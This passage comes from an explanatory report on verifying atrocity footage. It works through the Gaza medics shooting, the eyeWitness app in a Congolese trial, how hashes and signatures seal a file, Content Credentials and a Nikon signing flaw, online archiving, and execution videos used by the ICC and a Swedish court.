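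Investigators therefore compare the metadata with what the video shows. The first ambulance was attacked shortly before 4 a.m., and the convoy finds it already disabled, so Radwan filmed after that. A satellite image from 10:48 shows the vehicles moved and new banks of earth that are absent from his footage, so he filmed before then. The glow in the east and the dark ground fit 5:09, when the sun was about 8 degrees below the horizon. Sunrise was at 5:42. The light does not fit a time an hour earlier, before twilight began, or an hour later, when the sun was up.

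The content alone puts the shooting at around 5 a.m. on 23 March, and the metadata narrows it to the minute. Their agreement rules out most innocent errors, such as a wrong time zone, but it protects less well against forgery, because a forger who knows when the sun rose can choose a matching date and time. It helps when a match comes from someone with no interest in supporting the video. Bellingcat checked a time of 5:00 against the light in the sky and published the result on 9 April. Eleven days later, the military's own inquiry said that drone operators had warned the troops about an approaching convoy at 5:06.

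### Joining the recordings

Besides Radwan's video, there were recordings of two phone calls, both held by the Red Crescent. Ashraf Abu Libda, a Red Crescent volunteer who also died, was on the phone to headquarters for 97 seconds during the attack. Asaad al-Nasasra, the only survivor from the convoy, made the other call at around 6:55.

To align two recordings, an analyst finds sharp events that both devices captured, such as shots, door slams or flashes, and measures the time between them. Gunfire from several people is irregular, so the gaps form a pattern that is very unlikely to occur twice. The analyst slides one recording along the other until the patterns match, then checks the fit at both ends, because devices run at slightly different speeds and phone calls drop fragments of sound. Sounds, unlike flashes, need correcting for distance, since a phone 34 metres farther from a gun picks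 up the shot a tenth of a second later.

Earshot and Forensic Architecture matched 109 gunshots across Radwan's video and Abu Libda's call. The call overlaps with the last 42 seconds of the video and continues for 52 seconds after the video stops. Once the recordings are aligned, a known time for one gives the time of the other, so the Red Crescent's log of call times provides a check on the clock in Radwan's phone. Aligning the recordings also shows that the two men announced the soldiers' arrival at the same moment.

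The investigators then built a 3D model of the site from satellite images and recreated frames of the video in it to locate the camera. They showed Abed and al-Nasasra the model during interviews. Al-Nasasra recognised himself between Radwan's fingers in a frame from seven seconds into the shooting. Another witness, a doctor named al-Bardawil whom soldiers had detained nearby with his son, said the troops opened fire when the medics got out to inspect the damaged ambulance. AURDIP's *Eyewitnesses Recount Deadly Israeli Assault on Medics in Gaza*, a republished New York Times article, says these accounts match the sequence in the video. The match would be stronger evidence if the witnesses had spoken before the video was public, as Abed did about the lights.

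Earshot and Forensic Architecture describe a "continuous assault" of more than two hours, from 5:09 to 7:13, but the three recordings cover only about a quarter of an hour of gunfire and its aftermath. For the time between recordings, Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, cites a Red Crescent spokesperson who said that a dispatcher reached a wounded paramedic, Saleh Muammar, at 5:45 and heard heavy gunfire. This evidence supports repeated shooting but doesn't show that it continued for two hours without a break.

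Accounts differ on when a UN vehicle was hit. The military says its troops fired on it at 5:18. Al-Nasasra remembers the vehicle arriving after sunrise, and the UN lost contact with it at 6:00. He also says he was on the phone to headquarters when it was hit, which would put the shooting later still if he meant the 6:55 call. None of the three recordings covers 5:18 or 6:00.

### Measuring distance from a gunshot

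Most rifle bullets travel faster than sound. A phone in the line of fire records a crack as the bullet's shock wave passes, and then the muzzle blast, which is the bang from the gun. The farther away the gun is, the longer the gap between the two sounds.

Let *d* be the distance to the gun, *v* the bullet's speed and *c* the speed of sound. The bullet takes *d*/*v* seconds to arrive and the bang takes *d*/*c*, so the delay between them is:

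*t* = *d*/*c* − *d*/*v*

Rearranged, this gives the distance:

*d* = *cvt* / (*v* − *c*)

If sound travels at 343 metres per second, the bullet travels at 800, and the sound of the shot reaches the phone 0.1 seconds after the bullet does, the gun was 343 × 800 × 0.1 / (800 − 343), or about 60 metres, away.

The formula assumes that the bullet flew almost straight at the phone, that its speed stayed roughly constant, that the analyst knows this speed, and that the crack and the bang come from the same shot. For the first shots at the convoy, Earshot measured a delay of 73 to 77 milliseconds. It used a bullet speed of 925 metres per second, because Abed had seen the soldiers carrying M16 rifles. For the speed of sound, it used 336 metres per second, based on an air temperature of 8°C. The formula then gave a distance of 38 to 41 metres.

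Two other specialists had already examined the same shots for Bellingcat. They measured nearly the same delay, but Robert Maher of Montana State University estimated a distance of 45 metres and Steven Beck of Beck Audio Forensics estimated 40. The difference comes almost entirely from the bullet speeds they assumed, which were 800 metres per second for Maher and 1,000 for Beck. Earshot's margin of under two metres is therefore too narrow unless Abed was right about the rifle. An error of five degrees in the temperature would change the result by only about half a metre.

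The direction of fire matters more. A bullet that passes to one side of the phone produces a shorter delay for the same distance, so the formula puts the gun too close. A shot from 52 metres that passed nine metres to the side would produce the same 75-millisecond delay as one fired straight at the phone from 40 metres. Earshot dealt with this by choosing shots that seemed to hit something beside Radwan. Al-Nasasra said the first ones struck their ambulance, and a later one has a metallic ring.

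Bullet holes in the vehicles would have been a better guide to the direction of fire than the sound, but the army had crushed the vehicles at Rafah. In Forbidden Stories' *Anatomy of a Shooting*, an investigation into gunfire at a television crew in the West Bank, Maher and Earshot could combine the sound with damage to the camera.

Earshot also used echoes to locate the guns. Israeli forces had flattened so much of Tel al-Sultan that the model contained only one surface likely to return a clear, late echo, a concrete wall 130 metres south of Radwan. In the first four minutes, at least 50 shots had an echo 558 to 603 milliseconds after the bang, which means the echo had travelled about 190 to 200 metres farther than the direct sound. Earshot simulated the paths and placed the guns on a raised sandbank 38 to 48 metres to the southeast.

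During the last 90 seconds of the video, the echo delay grew to 779 milliseconds. A gun fired right beside the phone would produce a delay of 774 milliseconds, the time sound takes to travel 130 metres to the wall and 130 back. A gun anywhere directly north of Radwan would produce the same echo, so the echo alone does not prove that the soldiers had reached him. But the delay between crack and bang also shrank, to between 0 and 17 milliseconds, which corresponds to a distance of at most nine metres. The two methods have different weaknesses, so together they are strong evidence that the shooters advanced. They covered about 50 metres in 90 seconds, which is little more than half the speed of about one metre per second that Earshot gives.

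Earshot's most serious finding is that someone shot Abu Libda from one to four metres away. This estimate relies on three shots recorded in his phone call, each with a pair of very early echoes that Earshot attributes to two of the parked ambulances. The investigators call the position of one ambulance only approximate, and al-Nasasra says that someone had tried to drive it away under fire. A small error in its position would change the estimated distance by several metres. The broader conclusion, that soldiers were firing from among the vehicles, is more secure. It also fits al-Nasasra's account and the Hebrew voices heard close to both phones.

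The number of shots is uncertain because separating overlapping shots from their echoes takes judgement. Earshot found at least 910 across the three recordings, 844 of them in Radwan's video. Two experts commissioned by BBC Verify found more than 100, and Bellingcat's experts spoke of hundreds. These figures don't conflict, because they are all minimums. Bellingcat counted about 150 cracks in the first 30 seconds and warned that some were probably reflections.

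Earshot detected a crack in 789 of the 844 shots and concluded that at least 93 percent of the fire was aimed towards the convoy. But a crack doesn't establish aim that precisely, because a phone can in principle pick one up from an M16 bullet whose path points almost 70 degrees away from it. Bellingcat said only that the bullets were travelling generally towards the microphone. It said it could not rule out an exchange of fire, and sound alone probably can't settle whether there was one.

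The audio only partly corroborates the survivors' accounts, although Earshot and Forensic Architecture also say it does so "in detail". The survivors themselves supplied some of the inputs to the analysis, including the type of rifle, where the first bullets struck and the direction of fire. The lengthening echoes and shrinking delays are better corroboration because that trend is in the recording regardless of what anyone remembers.

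### The military's explanation

*Summary of the Examination Into the Incident Involving Rescue Teams and Vehicles*, published by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) on 20 April 2025, describes a misunderstanding in a dangerous combat zone. According to the IDF, troops lying in ambush for militants had let other vehicles and ambulances pass before they fired on one vehicle that they thought belonged to Hamas. About an hour later, surveillance reported five vehicles approaching fast. The vehicles stopped close to the troops, and people jumped out. The deputy battalion commander believed that Hamas fighters had come to help the occupants of the first vehicle, and he ordered his men to fire. Because of poor visibility, he did not at first recognise the ambulances. The IDF adds that Hamas repeatedly uses ambulances to move fighters and weapons.

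The summary says six of the dead were Hamas members, whereas Shoshani had earlier said nine were militants. It reports no evidence of executions and calls such claims "blood libels". It says the decision to crush the vehicles was wrong but denies any attempt to hide what happened.

According to Fabian's *Admitting 'errors,' IDF fires officer over killing of 15 rescue workers*, the inquiry traced the false statement about the lights to inaccurate testimony from soldiers. It also found that the troops charged at the vehicles, fired for around three minutes, stopped when they reached the road, and then realised that the people they had shot were unarmed. The admission that the people were unarmed is stronger evidence against a gun battle than any audio analysis.

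The recordings support parts of this account. The convoy pulled up quickly, in 19 seconds, and the crews got straight out. But the gunfire in Radwan's video lasts five and a half minutes, not three, as anyone with a copy can check. If Earshot is right, the troops also stayed in place for the first four minutes and were still firing once they were among the ambulances.

The video can't show what the commander saw. According to Fabian, the inquiry found that the commander could see only the fire engine from his position, took it for an ordinary truck, and could not fully see its lights. But the newspaper Haaretz reported that a reconstruction with the commanding officer showed the flashing lights would have been clearly visible. In Forensic Architecture's model, the soldiers on the sandbank also have a clear view. However, the model's terrain data has a resolution of only 30 metres, and the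 investigators added the smaller hills from photographs taken after bulldozers had reworked the site.

The army dismissed the deputy commander, partly for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report, and reprimanded a brigade commander. The Red Crescent called the inquiry's findings "full of lies". Sixteen months later, the IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026), published on 19 August, stated that the shooting raised "a reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct" and that military police would investigate. Investigations of soldiers for killing Palestinians rarely end in convictions, according to Israeli rights groups cited in Ayyub and al-Mughrabi's *Israel admits its troops killed 5-year-old Hind Rajab in Gaza* (2026).

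## Congo, 2018: photographs recorded and sealed for a court

Anyone can edit the date and coordinates in an ordinary phone file, so the opposing side in a trial can always suggest that they were altered. In July 2017 a lawyer went to South Kivu, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to document mass graves for a trial where that challenge might arise. The legal team used eyeWitness to Atrocities, an Android app that the International Bar Association (IBA) launched in 2015 to record images in a form that courts would accept.

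The graves dated from May 2012. Fighters from the FDLR, a rebel group founded by Rwandan Hutu refugees, attacked the village of Lumenje on about 5 May and killed 14 people. Nine days later they attacked neighbouring Kamananga and killed 34, according to CERDHO (2025), a human rights centre at the Catholic University of Bukavu. The attackers believed that the villagers supported a rival militia. The Congolese army later captured two commanders, Gilbert Ndayambaje and Evariste Nizeyimana, and a military court from Bukavu tried them at Kalehe, close to the villages. According to *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time*, a report by the news site JusticeInfo, the court sentenced both men to life on 21 September 2018. It convicted them of murder and torture as crimes against humanity, and of looting and burning as war crimes.

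### What the images added to the trial

Accounts differ on whether the app's images were all photographs. Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes*, by lawyers who worked on the case as international counsel, says that the court admitted "digital photography" captured with the app. Wright's *EyeWitness to Atrocities* gives a figure of 92 photographs of graves and survivors' injuries, without citing a source. Other reports say that the app recorded video too. WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo*, a joint statement by three organisations that helped the victims' lawyers, says that the lawyer's footage of the graves was video and that the judges saw an extract. Counsel also made a short video to present the main images in court, which may explain some of the confusion. The difference matters little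 for authentication, because the app treats video and photographs the same way.

The photographs date from five years after the killings. They were evidence of the crime because they could show that graves existed, where they were and how far they extended, but they could not show who had done the killing and so did not link the two commanders to it.

In *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes* (2019), Chiara Gabriele of TRIAL International, a Swiss group that supported the victims, said the images helped to show the extent of the graves, which the court could not visit for security reasons. Her colleague Guy Mushiata recalled that the atmosphere in the courtroom changed dramatically when the footage was shown. That effect is a less reassuring point in the images' favour, because judges can be shocked by a grave without learning anything about who put the bodies there.

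The weight the court gave the images is unknown. The full written judgment was still unavailable when JusticeInfo returned to the case in *Mass atrocities?* some months later, and CERDHO's case note quotes the judgment only on whether the Congolese state should compensate the victims. Wendy Betts, then director of the eyeWitness project, said in TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* (2019) that audiovisual material "cannot stand alone in a trial" and has to accompany testimony and other evidence. Almost everyone who has described the images' role helped to develop the app or bring the case. It is safe to say that the court admitted the images, but it is unclear whether it would have convicted the men without them.

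The three organisations announced the first use of video evidence in a Congolese trial. Gabriele made the narrower and more plausible claim that Congolese courts had seen audiovisual evidence before, but none from an app that records its own verification data. Such cases remain rare. eyeWitness held more than 7,000 submissions by mid-2019. Yet *Technology meets justice* (2025), the International Bar Association's review of the app's first ten years, names no criminal convictions besides these. It also lists compensation claims in Ukraine and submissions to UN bodies.

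### From the phone to the server

When someone takes a photograph or records a video with the app, it saves the GPS coordinates, date, time, phone's movements, and nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi networks, according to IJNet's *How eyeWitness to Atrocities empowers journalists to record evidence of international crimes*. The towers and networks help check the coordinates, because a forger who feeds the phone a false GPS position would also have to fake the towers it detects to match.

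The app then computes a hash and saves the file in encrypted storage, outside the phone's photo gallery. The user can disguise the app's icon, or quickly delete the app and everything in it, which could matter a great deal at a checkpoint. Law Society of Ireland's *IBA-backed app helps document war crimes* (2021) explains that witnesses decide whether to upload their images to a server hosted by the legal data company LexisNexis, and that the system records who has had access to them. Users can share footage only after uploading it, so anyone can check later versions against the master copy on the server.

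The file goes from the phone to the server and then to the lawyers, which keeps the chain of custody short. Betts and Vazquez Llorente (2020), in *Making Your Metadata Matter Part 2*, advise activists choosing an app to ask when it generates metadata and who could alter that metadata afterwards. An activist who exports a video to a personal drive or email account will have to convince a court that nobody changed it there, which may be hard even if nobody did.

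### How a hash and a signature seal a file

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, divides the file into blocks of 64 bytes and scrambles the first block into a 256-bit number. It then scrambles that number with the second block, and so on to the end of the file, where the final number is the hash. Because each step depends on the one before, changing a single pixel value near the start of a video changes every later number, including the hash. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

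A phone can compute the hash while it records, so the hash is ready almost as soon as the recording stops. Betts and Vazquez Llorente point out that computing it later leaves time to edit the video first.

SHA-256 has 2^256 possible hash values, so unless it has a hidden weakness, a forger has no realistic chance of making a different video that matches an existing hash. The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 are less safe. Researchers have made pairs of different files that share a hash under each function, which would let a dishonest filmer prepare two versions of a video in advance and swap them later.

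A hash alone does not stop forgery, because anyone who alters a file can compute a new hash for the altered version. eyeWitness keeps the original hash on its server, where the forger can't reach it. Alternatively, the device can sign the hash. An earlier app, described in Guardian Project's *CameraV app and the InformaCam System*, gave each file a digital signature unique to the device's camera sensor.

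Signing requires a pair of keys. The device keeps the private key secret, ideally in a chip that never releases it, and anyone may have the public key. The device writes a short record containing the hash of the video, the time, the coordinates and an identifier for the device. It then hashes this record and uses the private key to turn the result into a signature. The device signs the whole record because, if it signed only the hash of the video, someone could attach a different time or place to the same footage.

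A toy version of RSA, one of the standard methods, shows how this works. Multiply two primes, 3 and 11, to get 33. Let the private key be 7 and the public key 3, and suppose that the hash of the record is 4. The device computes:

4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33

The signature is 16. To check it, a reader uses the public key:

16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33

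The signature gives 4, which matches the record's hash. If someone alters the record so that its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4 and the check fails. To sign the altered record, the forger needs the private key, which is easy to work out in this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA systems typically use numbers of more than 600 digits, which are far harder to factor. Many devices instead use elliptic-curve signatures, which serve the same purpose with shorter keys.

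A reader who receives the video years later makes three checks:

1. Compute the hash of the video and compare it with the one in the record. A mismatch means that the video has changed.
2. Use the public key to check the signature on the record. A failure means that the record has changed or that a different key signed it.
3. Check the certificate, a document in which an organisation that the reader trusts vouches for the owner of the key. The certificate must have been valid when the device signed, and the issuer must not have revoked it.

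If all three succeed, the video and its record have not changed since someone signed them with that key. The time in the record is still only what the device's clock showed. An independent time-stamping service can add its own signed time, which proves that the file existed by then, but not how much earlier it was recorded.

None of this shows that the scene was real. A device will also sign footage of actors, or of a screen playing an AI-generated video. The location data makes such fakes harder to produce. To fake the South Kivu photographs, a forger would have had to falsify the phone's location data, or go to the villages and either dig false graves or photograph a screen. The IBA's claim that the app can answer questions about place and date "with certainty" is therefore too strong, although forgery on that scale was unlikely, given that villagers could also describe the graves.

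The sealing process can itself become an issue at trial. According to Just Security, any party may ask for documents that explain how the software works, and failing to supply them may put admissibility at risk. The same lawyers worry about defendants who cannot afford an expert to challenge the evidence. Their worry is reasonable because a judge may be less sceptical of a photograph with coordinates and a long code attached, even if nobody in court understands the code.

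### Content Credentials

The eyeWitness system depends on one organisation's app and server. Content Credentials are meant to let any camera, editing program or website do something similar. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

Each signed file has a manifest, which contains statements about the file, such as which device made it, when, and whether an AI model generated any of it. The manifest also contains a hash of the picture or video, and a signature covers both the statements and the hash. The hash can't cover the bytes that store it, so the manifest specifies which part of the file to leave out of the calculation. The signing certificate identifies the camera maker, software company or publisher responsible for the signature.

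When someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest to the file and keeps the old one. Suppose a phone signs a video of a protest, and an editor then shortens it and blurs a child's face. The second manifest lists these edits, identifies the first version as its source, and has its own signature. A reader can follow the history back to the phone, but needs a copy of the original to see what the editor removed. If the editor uses a program that ignores the standard, the hash no longer matches and the recorded history ends there.

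Valid credentials do not mean that a video is real. Some AI companies attach them to their own models' output to mark it as AI-generated, so a reader has to read the manifest's contents as well as check that it is valid.

In 2026, devices that support the standard include Leica's M11-P, several Sony cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phones, which sign photographs taken in their camera app. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attach credentials to pictures edited with their AI tools, which helps identify altered images but does not help authenticate an ordinary recording. Manufacturers added support for photographs before video, and most of the cameras are expensive professional models. A bystander who films a shooting on a cheap or old phone will usually have an unsigned file.

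A signed file often loses its credentials when someone posts it. Platforms that remove other metadata from uploads may remove the manifest too. Even if a platform keeps the manifest, re-encoding the video for streaming changes its bytes, so the hash no longer matches. A platform could choose to check the original on arrival and sign a new manifest for the re-encoded version. The standard also allows an invisible watermark that leads to a copy of the manifest stored elsewhere.

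### A signed photograph of a pug flying a plane

Nikon brought Content Credentials to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, in a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. The camera's manual describes the provenance record as "difficult to tamper with". Nikon confirmed a serious flaw within about a week of the launch.

Adam Horshack, a photographer, found a flaw in the Nikon Z6III's multiple exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. He first got the camera to sign an image from another camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he then used AI to generate a picture of a pug piloting an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and inserted it into a file from a second Z6III. His certified camera signed the picture through the multiple exposure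 mode. The result was an exact digital copy of the AI image, with a valid signature attributing it to a Nikon camera.

The camera's software accepted a picture that had not come through the lens, and the camera signed it, so Horshack did not have to break the hash or the signature. A court that hears evidence about how strong the cryptography is should also ask how the picture reached the part of the device that signs.

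Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. The suspension stopped new users from installing a certificate, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners synchronised them with Nikon's website. The revocation was supposed to cover those cameras. However, the checking tools then available did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the pug image as valid. When Horshack forced a tool to check, it rejected the image. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic.

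The episode produced both errors that courts fear. A reader with default settings would have accepted a fabricated image. A reader with the right settings would have rejected it, along with every genuine photograph signed during those weeks. Nikon told its customers that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Owners of genuine photographs would have had to authenticate them in some other way.

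### People who cannot sign their footage

WITNESS, which trains people to use video in defence of human rights, has helped develop the C2PA standard but has long warned about its side effects. It worries most that once signed footage is common, people will treat missing credentials as a sign of fakery. That would disadvantage people with old phones, people whose footage has passed through messaging apps, and those who must stay anonymous for their safety.

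The coalition replies that credentials are voluntary and that a manifest need not name the person who filmed. An editor can also remove sensitive details, such as a location, from an earlier manifest while leaving a note that something was removed. The coalition adds that credentials describe where a file came from, not whether its content is true, so their absence should not count against the file.

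This answers the worry about forced identification fairly well, although a device's certificate or a precise location could still help someone identify the filmer. It answers the main concern less well, because the coalition cannot control what viewers infer, and an unsigned clip will look more suspicious as the standard becomes more widely used. Suppose a viewer thinks a clip is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and fakes never carry valid credentials. If 5 percent of genuine clips are signed, learning that this one is unsigned lowers the chance that it is genuine only from 50 to 49 percent. If 90 percent are signed, the chance falls to 9 percent.

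It would be a mistake to apply the general signing rate to everyone. If activists under a hostile government sign only 5 percent of their footage, a missing signature on one of their clips means almost nothing, even if 90 percent of people elsewhere sign theirs. A judge could hear evidence about the activists' lower rate, which a viewer scrolling past the clip won't have.

Anonymity is already a drawback in court. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, describes a mock trial in September 2023 that used a real video of an airstrike in Yemen. The jurors generally accepted expert evidence that the video was authentic and spent little time on deepfakes, but they were uneasy that the person who filmed it could not testify. Credentials that protected the filmer's identity would not have removed that unease. Generated video has improved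 greatly since 2023, so jurors today may worry more about fakery.

Hamilton and Okeowo (2025), in *Digital Evidence*, make a broader argument about who has the means to prove that footage is genuine. Okeowo is an associate director of WITNESS. In October 2020 Nigerian security forces opened fire on protesters at the Lekki Toll Gate in Lagos, and the musician DJ Switch streamed it live on Instagram. The information minister accused her of spreading fake news. The army first denied being there, then admitted it, but the government kept denying that anyone had died. A month later CNN published an investigation that supported the protesters' videos and matched bullet casings from the scene to the military's ammunition.

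Activists saw CNN's report as vindication, but Hamilton and Okeowo see it as evidence of a problem, because the people who filmed the shooting were not believed until a foreign broadcaster reported on it. They report that communities usually need basic skills, such as reverse image search, more than advanced tools. Credentials might have confirmed that the videos came from Lagos that night, but not how many people died. The government froze the bank accounts of 19 protesters, which helps explain why someone might not want a signed record of what they filmed.

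### Keeping footage that someone else posted

If a video wasn't sealed when it was recorded, an investigator who finds it online can only start a chain of custody when they download it. The Berkeley Protocol, the UN human rights office's guide to online investigation, explains how to do this.

The investigator records the web address and saves the page's source code, an image of the full page, the video file and any metadata in it. Comments and details of the uploader's account are worth saving too, because they may help establish who filmed the clip and when. The investigator also logs their own name, the time, the computer's network address and any online identity used to view the page, then hashes the saved files. A screenshot alone would be much weaker evidence, because anyone can edit a web page on their own computer before capturing it.

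One copy then goes into secure storage, and analysts work on duplicates. If someone brightens a duplicate or trims it for a presentation, they save it as a new file with its own hash and a note of what they did. The storage also has to last. The South Kivu trial came six years after the killings, and an archive may need to keep files playable for much longer.

An online platform may offer one video at several resolutions, or re-encode it months later, so two investigators who download the same post can end up with different hashes. A mismatch does not show that either of them tampered with the video. They would have to compare the pictures and sound directly to check whether the footage is the same.

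Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) have been willing to accept good records of custody. Opinio Juris' *Digital Evidence Before the ICC* (2025) describes the judgment against Patrice-Édouard Ngaïssona and Alfred Yekatom, two militia leaders from the Central African Republic. The judges saw no reason to doubt that Facebook material matched what the authorities had obtained from the company, and they dismissed unsupported allegations of tampering as speculative. Material that comes directly from a platform has an advantage over a private download because the company can confirm what its servers held. But in another ICC case, according to Leiden Guidelines' *Photographs*, judges could not determine the relevance of six photographs because they were undated.

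Investigators often have little time to save a post before a platform removes it. In 2017 YouTube's software for finding extremist material took down large numbers of videos and channels about the Syrian war. After a removal, the opposing side cannot compare the investigator's copy with the original, and the archive's log may be the only available proof that the post existed. A platform may keep the file for a while and give it to police or prosecutors, but human rights groups usually have no legal power to demand it.

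Mnemonic, a non-profit based in Berlin, tries to copy social media posts before they are removed. It grew out of the Syrian Archive, which began collecting footage of the war in Syria in 2014, and now runs similar archives for other conflicts, including those in Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine. Its staff hash the posts and store them with details of where they came from. Collecting early and widely is the main protection against removal, because nobody knows at the time which clip a prosecutor will ask for ten years later. It also means holding a lot of footage of people who never agreed to be in an archive.

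Well-meaning documenters can do harm in other ways. The lawyer Wayne Jordash told JusticeInfo about a man he met in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, where hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled from Myanmar. The man had started filming victims of sexual violence without hiding their identities or considering whether the interviews might traumatise them again. In September 2022 the ICC prosecutor's office and Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, published guidelines for civil society groups to help prevent such mistakes. They cover taking photographs and video, collecting online content and storing it, with an emphasis on avoiding harm and obtaining informed consent. They also discourage repeated interviews, which can distress a witness and produce conflicting statements that a defence lawyer will use. The guidelines are only advice, and following them does not guarantee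 that a court will admit the evidence.

In 2017, videos of the Myanmar military's attacks on the Rohingya began to appear on social media, while others existed only on witnesses' phones. According to Hamilton and Okeowo, WITNESS and Rohingya Vision, an online news site, set up the Rohingya Genocide Archive to save this footage before platforms removed it or phones were lost. WITNESS trained members of the community, who did the archiving and cataloguing.

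Their knowledge prevented errors that no hash could have caught. Alel Chaung and Aley Chaung are separate village tracts, but an outsider could easily have taken one name for a misspelling of the other and filed videos from both under one place. Many villages also had a Rohingya name that differed from the government's, and Google Maps used the government's. The military had razed some villages and begun building bases on the land, and even archivists born there had trouble finding them on a digital map. People who remembered where the villages had stood had to go back and send the archive the coordinates.

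## Libya and Syria: execution videos before war crimes courts

Some people who commit atrocities film their own killings and publish the videos, though most want such footage gone. These videos can show both the crime and the person responsible, which prosecutors usually have to prove separately. Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander who appeared in such videos, died before the International Criminal Court could try him. Swedish courts sentenced Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a Syrian fighter who also appeared in this kind of footage, to life in prison.

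### The warrants for Al-Werfalli

Al-Werfalli was a commander in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, an elite unit that fought in Benghazi as part of General Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army (LNA). On 15 August 2017, three ICC judges ordered his arrest for the murder of 33 people. The ICC's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) describes seven incidents, each from footage posted on social media.

| Footage posted | People killed | What Al-Werfalli does, according to the judges |
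|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2016 | 1 | Shoots a hooded person |
| 20 March 2017 | 3 | Shoots three kneeling men |
| 7 and 8 May 2017 | 1 | Shoots a kneeling man, whom a second gunman also shoots |
| About 22 May 2017 | 2 | Signals to two gunmen |
| 9 June 2017 | 4 | Signals to five gunmen |
| 19 June 2017 | 2 | Signals to two gunmen |
| 23 July 2017 | 20 | Orders gunmen to fire, and shoots one person himself |

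A posting date shows only that the killing had happened by then, so the judges dated the first incident to "on or before" 3 June 2016. They mention a spoken date only for the last video. In it, Al-Werfalli reads from a paper he calls a decree, to be carried out "today 17/07/2017". Gunmen then shoot 18 prisoners in orange jumpsuits, row by row, and two more die in a later segment.

The prosecutor also supplied witness interviews, the brigade's internal orders, posts by its media office, and reports by international and non-governmental organisations. Most of this material concerned the war, the brigade's structure and Al-Werfalli's rank. The judges cited little except the videos as evidence of the killings, and they did not discuss whether the videos were authentic. This may be partly because the case moved quickly. The prosecutor filed an urgent application nine days after the last video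 appeared, and the judges granted it two weeks later.

ICC judges can issue a warrant if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the suspect committed the crime, so they did not have to be sure. They need substantial grounds to send a case to trial, and they can convict only if convinced beyond reasonable doubt. The suspect also takes no part in the prosecutor's application for a warrant, so nobody had argued that the man in the videos was someone else.

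In the judges' descriptions of each of the first six incidents, he shoots or signals with his left hand. Roughly one person in ten is left-handed, so this helps to connect the videos to a single man, although it can't establish his name.

The judges examined the footage more closely in the ICC's *Second Warrant of Arrest* (2018), which concerns a massacre outside a Benghazi mosque where two car bombs had killed at least 30 people on 23 January 2018. A video from the next day shows a man in camouflage shooting ten kneeling, blindfolded prisoners in the head, one after another. This time the prosecutor submitted a report by an independent institute, which had found no trace of forgery in the locations, weapons or people shown. A witness also confirmed the location. The judges held that the video seemed authentic enough to rely on "at this stage of the proceedings".

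But the gunman mostly has his back to the camera, and the judges acknowledged that his face did not identify him, so they relied on other evidence. A spokesman for the LNA had said publicly that Al-Werfalli admitted the killings, and a letter apparently from Haftar to the ICC prosecutor said that Al-Werfalli had killed detained terrorists in reaction to the bombings. Statements from a suspect's own side are fairly strong evidence, but at a trial a defence lawyer could have argued that a general has reasons to present a massacre as one officer's outburst.

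The ICC ended the case without a trial in June 2022, more than a year after reports that unidentified gunmen had shot Al-Werfalli dead. According to a news report, *ICC says Libya militia suspect dead, drops case*, the judges established his death from witness statements, photographs and social media material.

Trial judges could still see some of the footage. In August 2025 the ICC unsealed a 2020 arrest warrant for Saif al-Nusr Suleiman Salem Sneidel, who allegedly belonged to a unit under Al-Werfalli's command. Libya Security Monitor's *LNA officer wanted on an unsealed ICC arrest warrant* (2025) reports that the allegations include murder and torture in the Benghazi area.

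### Sakhanh and the 41 hours

Sakhanh did not dispute the footage of himself shooting a prisoner. He said that he was carrying out a lawful death sentence.

*Sweden/Syria, Can Armed Groups Issue Judgments?* gives the background in extracts from the judgment in Heim. Sakhanh had held an Italian residence permit since 1999. In the spring of 2012 he joined an armed group in Idlib, in north-western Syria. Soon afterwards the group attacked a military post at Delbiya and captured Syrian soldiers, and members of the group shot seven of them on camera. Sakhanh reached Sweden in June 2013 and told the migration authorities that he had never taken part in fighting in Syria. They gave him refugee status that October, six weeks after the New York Times had published part of the execution video. Italian police identified him in the film, and he has been in custody since March 2016.

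Eurojust's *National Jurisprudence summary* describes a video published on YouTube as the central piece of evidence. According to the full judgments, which Eurojust (2017) published in an anonymised English translation, Sweden's National Forensic Centre examined the films and found strong support for the conclusion that the gunman was Sakhanh. It found very strong support for the conclusion that nobody had manipulated the sound or the objects around him. It counted at least six shots by him and 70 to 80 in total by nine gunmen. In the footage, forensic doctors saw bruises on five victims' backs that looked like blows from a baton, and judged them to be no more than a few days old.

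Sakhanh said that three judges had tried nine prisoners for rape and murder, acquitted two and sentenced seven to death. He said he had not attended the trial but had heard about it from the group's leader.

The district court in Stockholm considered the defence on its legal merits and held that an armed group may set up courts to discipline its own fighters or to keep order in territory it controls. The judges must have held office before the war, and they must apply pre-war law or something not much harsher. The accused must get a fair trial, including a chance to defend themselves and a right to appeal. It therefore mattered how long the soldiers had been prisoners before they died.

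According to Sakhanh, his group captured them in the early hours of 4 May 2012 and shot them on the afternoon of 7 May, about three and a half days later. The prosecutors argued that less than half that time had passed between the capture and the shooting.

They took the date of the capture from the group's Facebook page. At 20:35 UTC on 4 May, the group asked followers to pray for fighters carrying out an operation. At 03:44 UTC on 5 May, it announced nine prisoners and said that the attack had lasted from midnight to 3 a.m. that day. It repeated the date and hours when a follower asked on 7 May.

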